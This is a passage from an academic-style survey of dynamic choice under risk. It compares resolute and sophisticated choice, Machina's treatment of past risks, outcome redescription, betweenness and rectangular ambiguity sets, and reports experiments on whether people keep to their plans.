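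Ordinary commitments also involve other people. The driver has kept one side of a bargain and is relying on the traveller to keep the other, which gives the traveller a moral reason to pay. The agent in the running example has made no promise to anyone, and no one else is worse off if it takes A. The comparison with promises is therefore strongest where the agent has some reason to treat its earlier self as a party to an agreement, as McClennen suggests, rather than just as someone whose preferences it used to share.

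### Whether people keep to their plans

McClennen's theory also requires that agents be able to keep to their plans. Experiments can test how people behave in gambles that unfold in stages, but they are difficult to design. If experimenters give people many tasks and pay out on one at random, the random draw joins the tasks into one large decision tree. Someone who ranks plans for the whole session might choose differently in each task than someone who treats the tasks separately.

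Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used real payments in a design that did not presuppose any principle of dynamic choice. They broke down the common ratio effect, the pattern in the running example, into possible violations of four such principles. They found violations of timing independence, which requires a person to make the same choice whether they decide before or after an earlier risk is resolved. In the running example, this means giving the same answer before E as after it. The result suggests that people who violate independence do not simply stick to the choice they would have made at the outset.

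In a later experiment, reported in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) tested separability directly. They gave 377 people a single paid task each. The choice was between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose straight away. The others first had to survive either one risk or a series of six, with a 25% overall chance of survival in both cases, and those who failed got nothing from the task.

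| Before the choice | People who reached the choice | Share who took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier risk | 48 of 48 | 56% |
| One earlier risk | 50 of 162 | 48% |
| Six earlier risks | 46 of 167 | 52% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Yet most of these people did not have expected-utility preferences. In hypothetical choices after the task, 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to £8 for certain, but 88% preferred the riskier option when the experimenters divided both chances by 20. In another pair of questions, dividing the chances by five raised the share from 54% to 88%. If the survivors had kept to the choice that such preferences favour at the outset, many more of them should have gambled than in the group with no earlier risk, but slightly fewer did.

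The participants' explanations support the same conclusion. Of the 144 people who reached the choice, only four mentioned anything that had happened before it. The experiment compared groups, so it could have missed a few resolute people, but it provides no evidence that resoluteness is typical.

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, reached a very different result. They gave 71 people in Rome 27 problems and paid out on one chosen at random. In each problem, a person divided €40 between two options, left and right. One option was selected at random, and the person divided the money they had put on it between two further options. One of those was then selected at random, and the person's payoff for the problem was the amount they had put on it.

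The researchers used a rank-dependent model to work out how people of different types would divide the money. The table shows one example, in which the person is moderately risk-averse and left has a 60% chance at every stage. The last column assumes that chance selects left first.

| Type | Puts on left at first | Then puts on left again |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | €25.55 | €12.78 |
| Resolute | €25.55 | €18.33 |
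| Sophisticated | €20.00 | €10.00 |
| Myopic | €20.00 | €10.00 |

The naive and resolute types start with the same division because they have the same plan. The naive type then reconsiders and splits the remaining money evenly, while the resolute type carries out the plan. The sophisticated type starts differently because it foresees the even split. The sophisticated type matches the myopic type in this problem, but the two differ in others.

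The resolute model fitted 39 of the 71 people best (55%), the sophisticated model 16, and the naive and myopic models another 16 between them. Among the 35 people whose estimated preferences differed significantly from expected utility, 24 were resolute, seven sophisticated, two naive and two myopic. The published version, *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2011), also reports that the majority were resolute.

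These are inferences from how well each model fits, because nobody in the experiment had to state a plan. For 35 of the 71 people, no model fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. The test classified 61% of the other 36 as resolute. In the researchers' simulations, the method misclassified a myopic person as resolute 12% of the time, which is too rare to explain the majority. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito 2009) reports an earlier experiment in which slightly more people were naive than resolute and very few were sophisticated.

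Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, studied bets with unknown rather than known chances. The 157 participants bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 200, half of them odd-numbered and half even-numbered. Each half contained 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, the same in both halves.

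Before learning whether the card was odd or even, a participant could bet on blue if it was odd and yellow if it was even. However many blue cards there were, this bet had exactly 67 chances in 200 of winning, against 66 in 200 for betting on red throughout. But once the participant learned that the card was odd, blue had an unknown chance of winning, while red's was known. Someone who dislikes unknown chances would then want to switch to red, so, as in the running example, learning that one branch is impossible reverses a preference.

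Across all participants, 66% were dynamically consistent and 73% satisfied separability, which the researchers call consequentialism. The 51 people who disliked unknown chances are a better test, because they face the conflict. Of these, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated separability. Of the 22 in this group who first chose the combined bet on blue and yellow, 17 switched to red after learning whether the card was odd or even, and only four kept their original choice.

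Even the 66% overstates how many people kept to a considered plan. It includes many who bet on red from the start, although the combined bet gave a slightly better chance. Without them, the figure falls to 39%. On the other hand, the participants did not know that they would get to choose again, so they had no reason to resolve in advance not to switch. The stakes were also tiny, since the researchers estimated that departing from the best choice cost about five cents.

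The experiments give conflicting results on how common resoluteness is, and their designs differ too much to settle the matter. Hey and Panaccione's participants could get used to the same kind of problem over 27 repetitions, and their first decision already required them to think about how to divide the money. Cubitt and colleagues gave each person one simple choice, with nothing to divide. Some violations of independence may not involve a conflict between plan and preference. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested reduction, dynamic consistency and separability on the same people, and found that violations of reduction depended on the size of the probabilities. A person who violates reduction isn't ranking plans by their final probabilities.

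If Hey and Panaccione's classification is roughly right, many people can keep to a plan, at least for modest sums and over a few seconds. This matters for McClennen's view, because a theory of rational choice that nobody could follow would be of little use. But Gustafsson can accept that people keep to their plans and still consider it irrational. And if most people abandoned their plans, that wouldn't refute McClennen, since they might be choosing badly.

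The experiments also don't show why someone keeps to a plan. A person who takes B after E might be acting against a preference for A, might have come to prefer B, or might have cared about the whole plan all along. Gustafsson objects to each of these differently, but an experimenter who sees only the choice of B can't tell which one occurred.

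## Letting past risks and missed chances count

After E, a resolute agent may have to keep B while still preferring A. Machina (1989) removed this conflict in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* by letting an agent's later preferences depend on the risks it has already run. Machina's agent prefers B after E, so it needs no resolve to carry out its plan.

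### How a past risk enters a later preference

At a choice node, Machina's agent puts each remaining option back into the original lottery, including the branches that chance has since ruled out, and ranks the resulting lotteries by its original preferences. Machina, as quoted by Lotito, describes the earlier risk as "consumed (or 'borne')" rather than irrelevant.

Let V(L) be the value the agent gives a lottery L at the outset. In the running example it had a 1/3 chance of C, so after E it values an option X at

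V(⅔X + ⅓C).

This makes A worth 0.50 and B worth 0.56. The agent prefers B, although it would take A in a fresh choice.

The agent used these same two values to rank its plans before E. This happens in every tree, because an option's value at a later node is the value of the whole plan that includes it. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* contrasts this account of Machina's method with work by the economists Karni and Safra, who apply the original preferences directly to what remains of the tree. They have to restrict those preferences to prevent reversals, while Machina's method rules reversals out by construction.

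The method doesn't change which option an expected-utility agent prefers, because leaving C in place adds the same amount, ⅓U(C), to the value of both.

Machina's agent can also use foresight without paying in the upfront pump. It reasons backward and sees that it would refuse to exchange B for A after E, so it declines the opening offer, keeps B, and never acts against its preference.

Lotito considers this model substantially equivalent to resolute choice, and the two kinds of agent behave alike when both have planned ahead. They can differ without a plan. Suppose an agent first thinks about the problem after E, and then learns that it had run a 1/3 risk of getting nothing. A resolute agent has no plan to follow, so it takes A, while Machina's agent takes B because the risk it ran still counts, even though it didn't know about it at the time.

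Under Machina's method, an agent's choice can depend on chances it missed as well as risks it escaped. In Raiffa's urn, drawing a white ball leads to a choice between $1M for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5M. Someone with the Allais preferences who chooses this way takes the certain $1M if an orange ball would have paid $1M, but gambles if an orange ball would have paid nothing. Raiffa meant the example to make this dependence on the orange prize look absurd, but Machina accepts it.

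### The mother's coin

Machina uses an example about fairness to show that a past chance can matter. A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to either of them. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance.

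Her preferences violate even the weakest version of independence. She prefers a coin toss to giving her daughter the treat. Now combine each of these with an equal chance of giving it to her son:

| Lottery | Daughter's chance | Son's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Half coin toss, half son | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Half daughter, half son | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first lottery is what her son is asking for, a second toss if his sister wins the first toss. She prefers the second lottery to the first because it is the fair toss she wanted all along, but this preference violates independence.

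Machina's method explains why she has no wish to toss again. With the branch in which her son won left in place, handing over the treat completes a fair lottery, and tossing again turns it into a lottery that favors him. Separability would instead have her choose as if she had never tossed the coin, so she would toss again, and then again after that. (Tossing again whichever child won would keep the chances equal, but she would never get to hand over the treat.)

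Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, trace the example to a version the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. They explain the preference by supposing that chances have diminishing value in themselves. If a half chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as getting it for certain, splitting the chance between two children does more good than giving all of it to one. They give two compatible reasons not to toss again. A second toss would leave one child with an overall chance of 3/4 and the other with 1/4, and the winner of the first toss may now own the treat.

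Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case with three people. The decision maker can give a good to the first person outright, or toss a coin between the other two. The toss makes the good slightly less valuable to whoever receives it. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances, but once the coin has landed, she could avoid the small loss by giving the good to the first person after all. They argue that she shouldn't. The past toss still matters to her choice because it gave the other two people a real benefit, a fair chance, which she would take away by ignoring the result.

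This is a good reply to anyone who finds separability self-evident. If outcomes record only who gets the treat, the mother's choice depends on a branch that didn't occur, and few people would call her irrational.

Another response is that this description of the outcomes is incomplete. "My daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" may be a different outcome from "I picked my daughter". If so, the toss isn't a mixture of the two outcomes the mother could have chosen outright, and her preference for it doesn't violate independence. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* argues instead that even very weak concerns for fair chances are inconsistent with the axiom.

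Bradley and Stefánsson see no need to settle this. If we describe the outcomes only by who gets what, keeping to the result of the toss violates separability. If we also include the chances each person had, keeping to it is formally compatible with separability, provided that we describe the outcomes of the one-shot version of the problem in the same way. The mother acts the same way under both descriptions, and she isn't dynamically inconsistent under either.

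### Whether past risks should matter when only money is at stake

Gul and Lantto treat the mother as a special case. They think her preference comes from fairness and from being unable to divide the treat, which may make it less relevant to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In their view, a past risk should count only if it changed what the agent can now get. If it didn't, the agent has nothing to be disappointed or elated about and should be willing to choose as it would have at the outset.

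Machina's agent can fail this test. Suppose u($3M) is exactly 3, so that A and B are each worth 1. The agent can take A now or toss a coin. On heads it gets B, and on tails it chooses between A and B.

| Plan | Value at the outset |
|---|---|
| Take A now | 1 |
| Toss the coin, and take B on tails | 1 |
| Toss the coin, and take A on tails | 0.886 |

Suppose the agent tosses the coin and it lands tails. A was as good as anything available at the outset, and the agent can still have it, so Gul and Lantto would let the agent take A. Machina's agent insists on B, because taking A is worth only 0.886 when the heads branch still counts.

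This counts against the idea that past risks matter because of how it felt to run them. It is less of a problem for an agent that cares about the overall distribution of outcomes, since the last plan gives a worse distribution by the agent's own ranking. The test also does not apply to the running example, where neither A nor B was available for certain until E occurred.

Bradley and Stefánsson raise an objection that does apply to the running example. The two usual explanations of the Allais choices are that people want to avoid the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million, and that they care more about eliminating the risk of getting nothing than about reducing it by the same amount. Someone with either motive should take a certain $1M whenever it is offered, whatever would have happened on another branch, and so should take it in both versions of Raiffa's problem.

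Likewise, the agent in the running example prefers A to B because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing. After E, taking A removes that risk completely. The agent might have got C earlier, but that doesn't bring the risk back, so the agent seems to have no reason to want B now. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that someone with Allais preferences should keep separability and give up reduction.

A defender of Machina can reply that the agent cares about its chance of ending up with nothing as measured from the outset, rather than the risk it faces at each moment. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) distinguishes attitudes to uncertain prospects that are part of an agent's ends from attitudes that matter only because of the outcomes those prospects may lead to. An agent that values a certain spread of risks for its own sake, as the mother values equal chances, still cares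 about the branch that didn't occur. But if an agent cares only about how much money it ends up with, that branch can no longer affect anything it wants.

Even an agent of the first kind has to decide how far back to look. Suppose two sisters have the same money and the preferences of the running example, and each can now choose A or B. Twenty years ago, one sister ran a one-in-five risk of ending up with nothing and never getting this offer. By Machina's method she values A at 0.67 and B at 0.70, so she chooses B, the gamble. Her sister, who ran no such risk, chooses A, the sure million.

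We can explain why the first toss still counts in the mother's case. Her son had an equal chance, and a second toss would undo that equality. It is hard to give a similar reason for the sister who gambles, because the old risk gave her nothing that she would now lose by taking A.

Machina's agent could stop counting risks after some time, say a year, but this would bring back the upfront pump. A trader could arrange for E to be settled more than a year before the last offer. By then the agent would prefer A and accept the exchange. It would foresee this and pay at the outset to prevent the exchange. To avoid the pump in such trees, the agent has to keep counting every risk in them, however old, and so has to remember what each unrealised branch would have paid.

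### When $0 is not just $0

The alternative to changing the agent's preferences is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Someone who ends up with nothing may feel much worse if they turned down a sure million than if they never had that option. If so, "$0 after giving up a sure million" and "$0" are different outcomes, and an agent can give them different utilities.

Expected utility theory can then account for the preferences in the running example. As before, let plain $0 have utility 0, $1M utility 1 and $3M utility 2.8. Let "$0 after giving up a sure million" have utility −1. The values below are expected utilities calculated without the weighting function.

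| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.90 |
| The two mixtures, in a single choice at the outset | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| The two plans, when the choice comes after E | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The agent still prefers A to B, and a 1/3 chance of $3M to a 2/3 chance of $1M. But when it has to choose after E, taking B means turning down a sure million, so it plans to take A, still prefers A when the time comes, and takes it.

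This agent would accept the opening offer in the upfront pump, because locking in B at a cost of 0.05 is worth 0.88 to it, while declining and later taking A is worth 0.67. The trader makes money, but the agent's payment spares it from ever having to refuse a sure million, so it feels no regret if B pays nothing. In that case it is better off than if it had refused every offer, so the trade doesn't meet the definition of a money pump.

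A defence this flexible might excuse anything. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome about a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclical. But Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, and not when the alternative is Rome. Staying at home then counts as two different outcomes, so the cycle disappears.

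Broome worries that the same move can remove any cycle, which would leave transitivity with no content. Independence faces the same problem. If the description of every prize includes the lottery it came from, no two lotteries share a prize, and no pattern of choices can violate the axiom.

Including past risks and missed chances in outcomes also interferes with the arguments for independence, because some of the decision trees those arguments rely on can't exist. For example, "$0 after giving up a sure million" can occur only in a tree where the agent could have had a sure million. But Hammond's proof requires trees that combine the outcomes in every possible way, and a money-pump argument requires its particular tree to be possible.

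### Rules for telling outcomes apart

Mamou describes two remedies that Broome proposes. Under the principle of individuation, outcomes are distinct if and only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the requirement of indifference, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but an agent must be indifferent between them unless some difference makes a preference rational. If Maurice's concern about cowardice isn't rational, he has gone wrong under either remedy, because the first treats staying at home as a single outcome and the second requires him to value the two versions of it equally.

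*Money-Pump Arguments* adopts a rule close to Broome's first remedy, on which two final outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Gustafsson applies it to a case like Maurice's and suggests, more charitably, that the man may care about being a coward rather than about what the alternative was as such. The outcomes to distinguish are then "at home and a coward" and "at home and not a coward". Someone can actually face a choice between the second outcome and mountaineering, so a trader can still build a pump against someone whose preferences over these outcomes are still cyclic.

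Both philosophers need to judge which concerns are rational, and the axioms don't provide a way to do so. Mamou regards this as a gap in decision theory. The theory assumes that a description of the problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it can't be used to check whether the description is legitimate. Another philosopher, James Dreier, tried to fill the gap by appealing to what the agent cares about. On Dreier's view, Maurice's choices are rational if he really cares how staying at home compares with the alternative he turned down, and irrational if he never noticed the cycle or noticed it and didn't care.

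Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer "staying at home when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering, a choice he could never face. Mamou replies with the example of a woman who makes the same three choices because Rome makes her homesick whenever she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home in every case, and so fail the test. Still, Dreier's basic question is sensible to ask someone who makes the Allais choices, because a person who says that $0 would feel the same either way can't appeal to regret.

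### Gustafsson's sunk-cost objection

Gustafsson uses his rule to argue against what he calls the Fine-Grained Approach to resoluteness. On this approach, the outcomes include whether the agent kept to its plan, so after E the agent can prefer to keep B.

Gustafsson thinks this preference is irrational because any reasons the agent had for adopting the plan no longer apply, and having adopted the plan is no reason to continue. In Gustafsson's cyclic example, the agent preferred the option its plan forbids even when it adopted the plan. In the running example, by contrast, the agent initially preferred taking B after E to taking A. The objection therefore has less support against this agent, though it still shows that a plan by itself is a weak reason to continue.

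In a variant, the agent cares about missed options instead of plans. It dislikes "B less 0.05 when I could have kept B for free", so it refuses to pay the trader. Gustafsson answers that a missed option is a sunk cost. Once an agent can no longer have something, the loss gives it no reason to choose differently, just as having paid for a bad meal gives someone no reason to finish it.

At the opening offer, however, the agent hasn't yet lost anything. Gustafsson replies that the agent can foresee that it would exchange B for A after E, so it was never going to keep "B if E, otherwise C" for free and should treat that lottery as already lost. This reply works against an agent that would take A after E, but not against Machina's agent, which would keep B and can therefore have the lottery for free. To show that Machina's agent would be wrong to keep B, Gustafsson has to assume that past risks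 are irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

### What the rules allow in the Allais choices

Someone who chooses Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, but Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, can describe the 1% chance of nothing in Gamble 2 as a chance of "$0 after giving up a sure million". Gamble 4 has no such outcome, because Gamble 3 doesn't guarantee a million. The table shows what follows under each rule.

| Rule | Are the two kinds of $0 different outcomes? | Verdict on the Allais choices |
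|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Yes, if the person says so | They satisfy independence, but so would any choices |
| Broome's principle of individuation | Only if the difference makes a preference rational | They satisfy independence if it does and violate it if it doesn't |
| Broome's requirement of indifference | Yes, but the person must value them equally unless the difference makes a preference rational | They are rational if it does; if it doesn't, the fault lies in preferring one $0 to the other |
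| Gustafsson's rule | Only if rationality permits a preference between them | They satisfy independence if it does and violate it if it doesn't |

The last three rules agree about who is rational, so the verdict depends on whether it is reasonable to care about the missed million. The sunk-cost objection is persuasive against someone who cares only about having missed it, but much less so against someone who expects to feel miserable, because the misery is still in the future when they choose. Rationality surely doesn't require anyone to be indifferent between $0 with that misery and $0 without it.

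The regret may have to be severe, though. Suppose $1M has utility 1, $5M has utility 1.2 and plain $0 has utility 0. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 then requires

0.11 > 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.01r,

where r is the utility of "$0 after giving up a sure million". So r must be below −1, which makes the regret worse than missing out on $1M in the first place. If $5M had utility 1.11, an r just below −0.1 would be enough.

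Regret over a sure thing also can't explain everything the rank-dependent agent does. That agent values a 90% chance of $1M at 0.818 and a 45% chance of $3M at 0.813, so it prefers the first. But it prefers a 1/3 chance of $3M to a 2/3 chance of $1M. These preferences violate independence, and neither choice involves a sure million. To reconcile them with independence by redescribing the outcomes, we would have to say that $0 after giving up a 90% chance of $1M is worse than $0 after giving up a 2/3 chance, and add further kinds of $0 for other probabilities. Someone might have feelings that vary this way. But if the only evidence for those feelings is that they make the choices fit the axiom, the redescription makes the axiom empty, as Broome feared.

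## Giving up other assumptions about choice over time

Machina and McClennen both keep reduction and give up separability. Bradley and Stefánsson instead advised someone with Allais preferences to keep separability and give up reduction. An agent that follows this advice chooses after E as it would in a fresh choice, and never wants to depart from its plan.

### Valuing a tree one stage at a time

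Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, studied lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. Under a principle called compound independence, replacing one of these tickets with a better one improves the whole lottery. Reduction, compound independence and continuity together imply expected utility. But either reduction or compound independence alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries. So an agent can keep compound independence, drop reduction and still have the preferences of the running example.

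Such an agent values a decision tree by starting at the last stage. It replaces each lottery there with its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum the agent likes just as much, and then values the earlier stage as if those sums were the prizes. In the running example, B is worth 0.933 once E has occurred. At the outset, the agent therefore treats "B if E, otherwise C" as a 2/3 chance of something worth 0.933, and it gives a 2/3 chance a weight of 1/2.

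| Lottery | Resolved in two stages | Resolved in one stage |
|---|---|---|
| A if E, otherwise C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B if E, otherwise C | 0.467 | 0.56 |

If the agent will learn about E before it learns whether B has paid out, it prefers the plan to take A and still prefers A after E, so its preference no longer reverses.

Both pumps for the running example now fail. In the naive pump, the agent refuses to pay for B, because B in two stages is worth less than the A it already has. In the upfront pump, locking in B is worth 0.467 minus the fee, while declining and later taking A is worth 0.50, so the agent declines and pays nothing.

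### Whether paying to merge the stages is a money pump

The agent still values a one-stage 1/3 chance of $3M at 0.56. Suppose it holds "B if E, otherwise C", with no later choice to make, and will hear about E first. For a fee of 0.05, a trader offers to hold back the news about E and announce only the final prize. The agent accepts, because the offer is worth 0.51 to it after the fee and refusing is worth 0.467. The same events determine the prize either way, so it ends up 0.05 poorer in every state than if it had refused.

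This is a money pump if the agent cares only about money, but if it also cares about how it hears the news, the fee has bought something it values. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, gives the example of an anxious student who wants an exam grade as soon as possible but would rather wait than get the mark for each question separately. Paying to avoid piecemeal news wouldn't be a mistake. The agent would still violate independence, because its four original preferences can all concern lotteries that resolve at once. Redescribing the outcomes to include regret, by contrast, could remove the violation.

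People do seem to have such tastes. Dillenberger describes an experiment by Bellemare and colleagues in which each participant had to keep their investment fixed for three periods. Those who expected a report after every draw invested less on average than those who would hear only the final result. In the economic models that Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) discuss, a person may pay to learn their lifetime consumption early even if they can do nothing about it. But in an experiment by Nielsen, in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, people paid to avoid early information when the choice was presented as a lottery in stages, and paid to get it when the choice was presented as a choice between sources of information. If a taste reverses when the choice is described differently, it probably doesn't reflect something the agent really cares about.

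The agent in the running example has a similar problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it gets A or B. The lottery is worth 0.956 to the agent if it hears the result of the toss first, and 0.857 if it hears only the final prize. It would therefore pay up to 0.098 to keep the stages apart, although it paid to merge them before. Dillenberger proves that a rank-dependent agent that always prefers to hear everything at once must be an expected-utility maximiser. So a simple dislike of suspense can't justify the agent's payments. It would need a more complicated taste that happens to follow its weighting function.

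Adding stages also lowers the lottery's value. If the agent has to survive ten equally risky steps to win $3M, with an overall chance of 1/3, the lottery is worth 0.35 instead of 0.56. As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the value approaches 0.31. For a broad class of other preferences, Dillenberger shows that enough stages can bring any lottery's value as close as we like to that of its worst prize. Someone who controls how the news arrives can therefore charge such an agent almost everything the lottery is worth to it.

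Chew and Epstein (1990) drop independence without taking this route. In *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, they face the same choice in a model of saving and keep a principle close to reduction. The consumer's preferences in their model can change from one period to the next, so the consumer plans by sophisticated choice.

### Betweenness

Gul and Lantto kept reduction and concluded that preferences over lotteries are well behaved in decision trees exactly when they satisfy betweenness. Betweenness means that an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. In the probability triangle, this makes the indifference curves straight but not necessarily parallel.

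The rank-dependent agent violates betweenness. When u($3M) is 3, it values A and B at 1 each but an even chance of the two at 0.886. A different formula, weighted utility, satisfies betweenness and can still produce every value in the running example. Each outcome has a weight g as well as a utility u, and the value of a lottery is

[p₁g₁u₁ + … + pₙgₙuₙ] / [p₁g₁ + … + pₙgₙ].

Let $0 have a weight of 2 and the other prizes a weight of 1, with the same utilities as before. B is then worth 1.4/1.5, or 0.933, and the two mixtures are worth 0.50 and 0.56. An even chance of A and B is worth 0.96, which is between the values of A and B.

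Gul and Lantto consider agents who choose complete plans by a continuous ranking that respects stochastic dominance. For such agents, they prove that betweenness is equivalent to each of three conditions on behaviour. One is the test from the previous section, under which a past risk counts only if it changed what the agent can now get.

Another assumption is that combining parts of the agent's best plans gives a plan that is also best. Suppose two plans for getting to work are tied for best: "drive if it rains, cycle if it's sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it's sunny". Then "drive if it rains, walk if it's sunny" must be just as good. Without this assumption, whether the agent should drive or take the bus on a rainy day could depend on what it would have done on a sunny one, even though both choices belong to best plans.

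The last condition is that, within any one tree, the agent chooses like an expected-utility maximiser, though its utility function may change from tree to tree. We can calculate these functions for the weighted-utility agent. If the agent's best plan in a tree is worth v, the agent can give each outcome the utility g(u − v) and choose at every node by expected utility.

| Situation | v | $0 | $1M | $3M | A | B |
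|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh choice between A and B | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Choice after E, planned at the outset | 0.56 | −1.12 | 0.44 | 2.24 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

So the agent takes A in a fresh choice and B after E. It therefore violates separability, like any other agent that ranks complete plans. Betweenness makes planning more orderly, but the agent must still know what the whole tree is worth before it can choose at a node. Gul and Lantto believe finding this value need not be much harder than an expected-utility maximiser's calculations. They conclude that a normative theory of choice over time must allow only preferences that satisfy betweenness.

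### Deviating from expected utility in only one stage

Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, look for agents that can work backwards through a decision tree with full separability. They add a requirement called sequential consistency, under which an agent that uses one family of models at each stage must also rank its complete plans by a model from that family. For instance, someone who finds the axioms of rank-dependent utility convincing shouldn't violate them when comparing plans.

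The agent that valued the running example in two stages fails this requirement. It applies its weighting function at each stage, but no rank-dependent formula matches the ranking of plans that results. To satisfy the requirement, it would have to follow one of these patterns:

| Family of models | Where it may depart from expected utility |
|---|---|
| Rank-dependent utility | Only in the last stage |
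| Betweenness | Only in the first stage |
| Weighted utility | Nowhere |
| Sets of probabilities, judged by the worst case | At every stage |

Under rank-dependent utility, the weight of a prize depends on which other prizes rank above it, including those on other branches. Working backwards requires the weights within a branch to stay the same when prizes on other branches change. Sarin and Wakker show that this is possible only if the agent weights the branches by ordinary probabilities.

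In the running example, the agent can therefore be cautious about whether B will pay but not about whether E will occur. At the outset, it values the plan to take A at 2/3 and the plan to take B at 2/3 × 0.933, or 0.622, so its plan agrees with its later choice. But its caution now depends on which risk comes last, and it is hard to see why a rational person's attitude to risk should depend on that.

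Sarin and Wakker do not require an agent to follow these patterns in every tree. The agent might value the same prizes differently if the events occurred in another order, which reduction would forbid. They suggest that people can give up separability, dynamic consistency or indifference to the order of events in particular situations without rejecting any of them everywhere. Their approach is flexible, but it provides no rule for choosing which principle to give up in a given situation. They also accept that anyone who dislikes the restrictions in the table can treat sequential consistency as an argument for expected utility.

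### Sets of probabilities

The last family in the table is for agents that don't know the exact probabilities. Such an agent considers a set of probability distributions, calculates an option's expected utility under each, and judges the option by the lowest result.

*Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill 2020) adapts Daniel Ellsberg's example about drawing balls from an urn. An investor is considering a company whose only drug is in trials. She knows that the drug has a 1/3 chance of regular performance, but knows nothing about how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. She can buy positions that each pay $10M if the drug performs in certain ways. The table gives the lowest chance of payment for each position, first under her original set of probabilities and then under an enlarged set explained below.

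| Pays if performance is | Lowest chance, original set | Lowest chance, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Regular or bad | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Good or bad | 2/3 | 0 |
| Regular | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Good | 0 | 0 |

She first prefers "good or bad" to "regular or bad", because the first has a known 2/3 chance of paying. Suppose the company will report whether performance is bad, and it reports that it isn't. "Good or bad" now pays only if performance is good, and "regular or bad" only if it is regular. The chance of regular performance could be anything from 1/3 to 1, while the chance of good performance could be zero. So she switches to "regular or bad", although both positions would have paid the same if performance had been bad.

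The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found exactly which sets of probabilities prevent this. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) explain in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the set must be "rectangular". It must include every combination of a probability the agent considers possible for the event, the probabilities it considers possible if the event happens, and those it considers possible if the event doesn't happen.

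The investor's original set is not rectangular. The chance that performance isn't bad could be anything from 1/3 to 1, and so could the chance that it is regular if it isn't bad, but the two must multiply to 1/3. A rectangular set lets them vary independently. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020), the agent enlarges its set in this way, and the reversal disappears because the agent prefers "regular or bad" from the start.

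Enlarging the set has a serious drawback. The investor knew that the chance of regular performance was 1/3, but in the enlarged set it can be anything from 1/9 to 1. She now even prefers a bet on "regular", which she knew had a 1/3 chance of winning, to a bet on "good or bad", which she knew had a 2/3 chance. Bastianello and colleagues accept this as a sensible response to the extra uncertainty that the report creates. But the report doesn't change what she knows about the drug, and she turns down the better of two bets with known chances before it even arrives.

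The method also applies to only one pattern of information at a time. If the company were instead going to report whether performance was good, she would need a different set. The method doesn't help the agent in the running example, who knows all the probabilities. A set with a single probability distribution is always rectangular, but judging options by the worst case in such a set is the same as maximising expected utility.

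### Consistency with the contingencies the agent envisages

Hill keeps separability and disputes the usual test of dynamic consistency. When the investor first chose "good or bad", she may not have been planning for a report that performance isn't bad. She might have expected a report on something else, or no report. Hill argues that her initial preferences need only agree with her preferences in the contingencies she actually envisages, so if one option is at least as good as another in all of them, it must be at least as good at the outset.

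Suppose she thinks the company may say nothing. If it says nothing, she will prefer "good or bad". If it reports that performance isn't bad, she will prefer "regular or bad". Since these later preferences disagree, neither initial preference conflicts with all of them. Hill constructs a case in which she expects silence with probability 2/3 and keeps both original preferences without being inconsistent.

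But suppose she knows that the company will report only whether performance is bad. Hill proves that if she is consistent in his sense, her set of probabilities must be rectangular, so she can't have her original preferences. He uses this result to defend those preferences, arguing that anyone who has them must not expect exactly that report, so the critic's decision tree is wrong for them.

This is a fair reply to a critic who imposes a tree on someone who has never thought about it, but it is less useful against a money pump, where the agent knows every offer in advance. The agent in the running example knows that it will learn whether E occurs. A is better if E occurs, and the plans do not differ otherwise, so Hill's condition requires the agent to prefer from the outset the plan to take A. An agent that values the tree in stages has this preference, but one that ranks plans by their final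 probabilities does not and is therefore inconsistent under Hill's condition.

### Refusing free information

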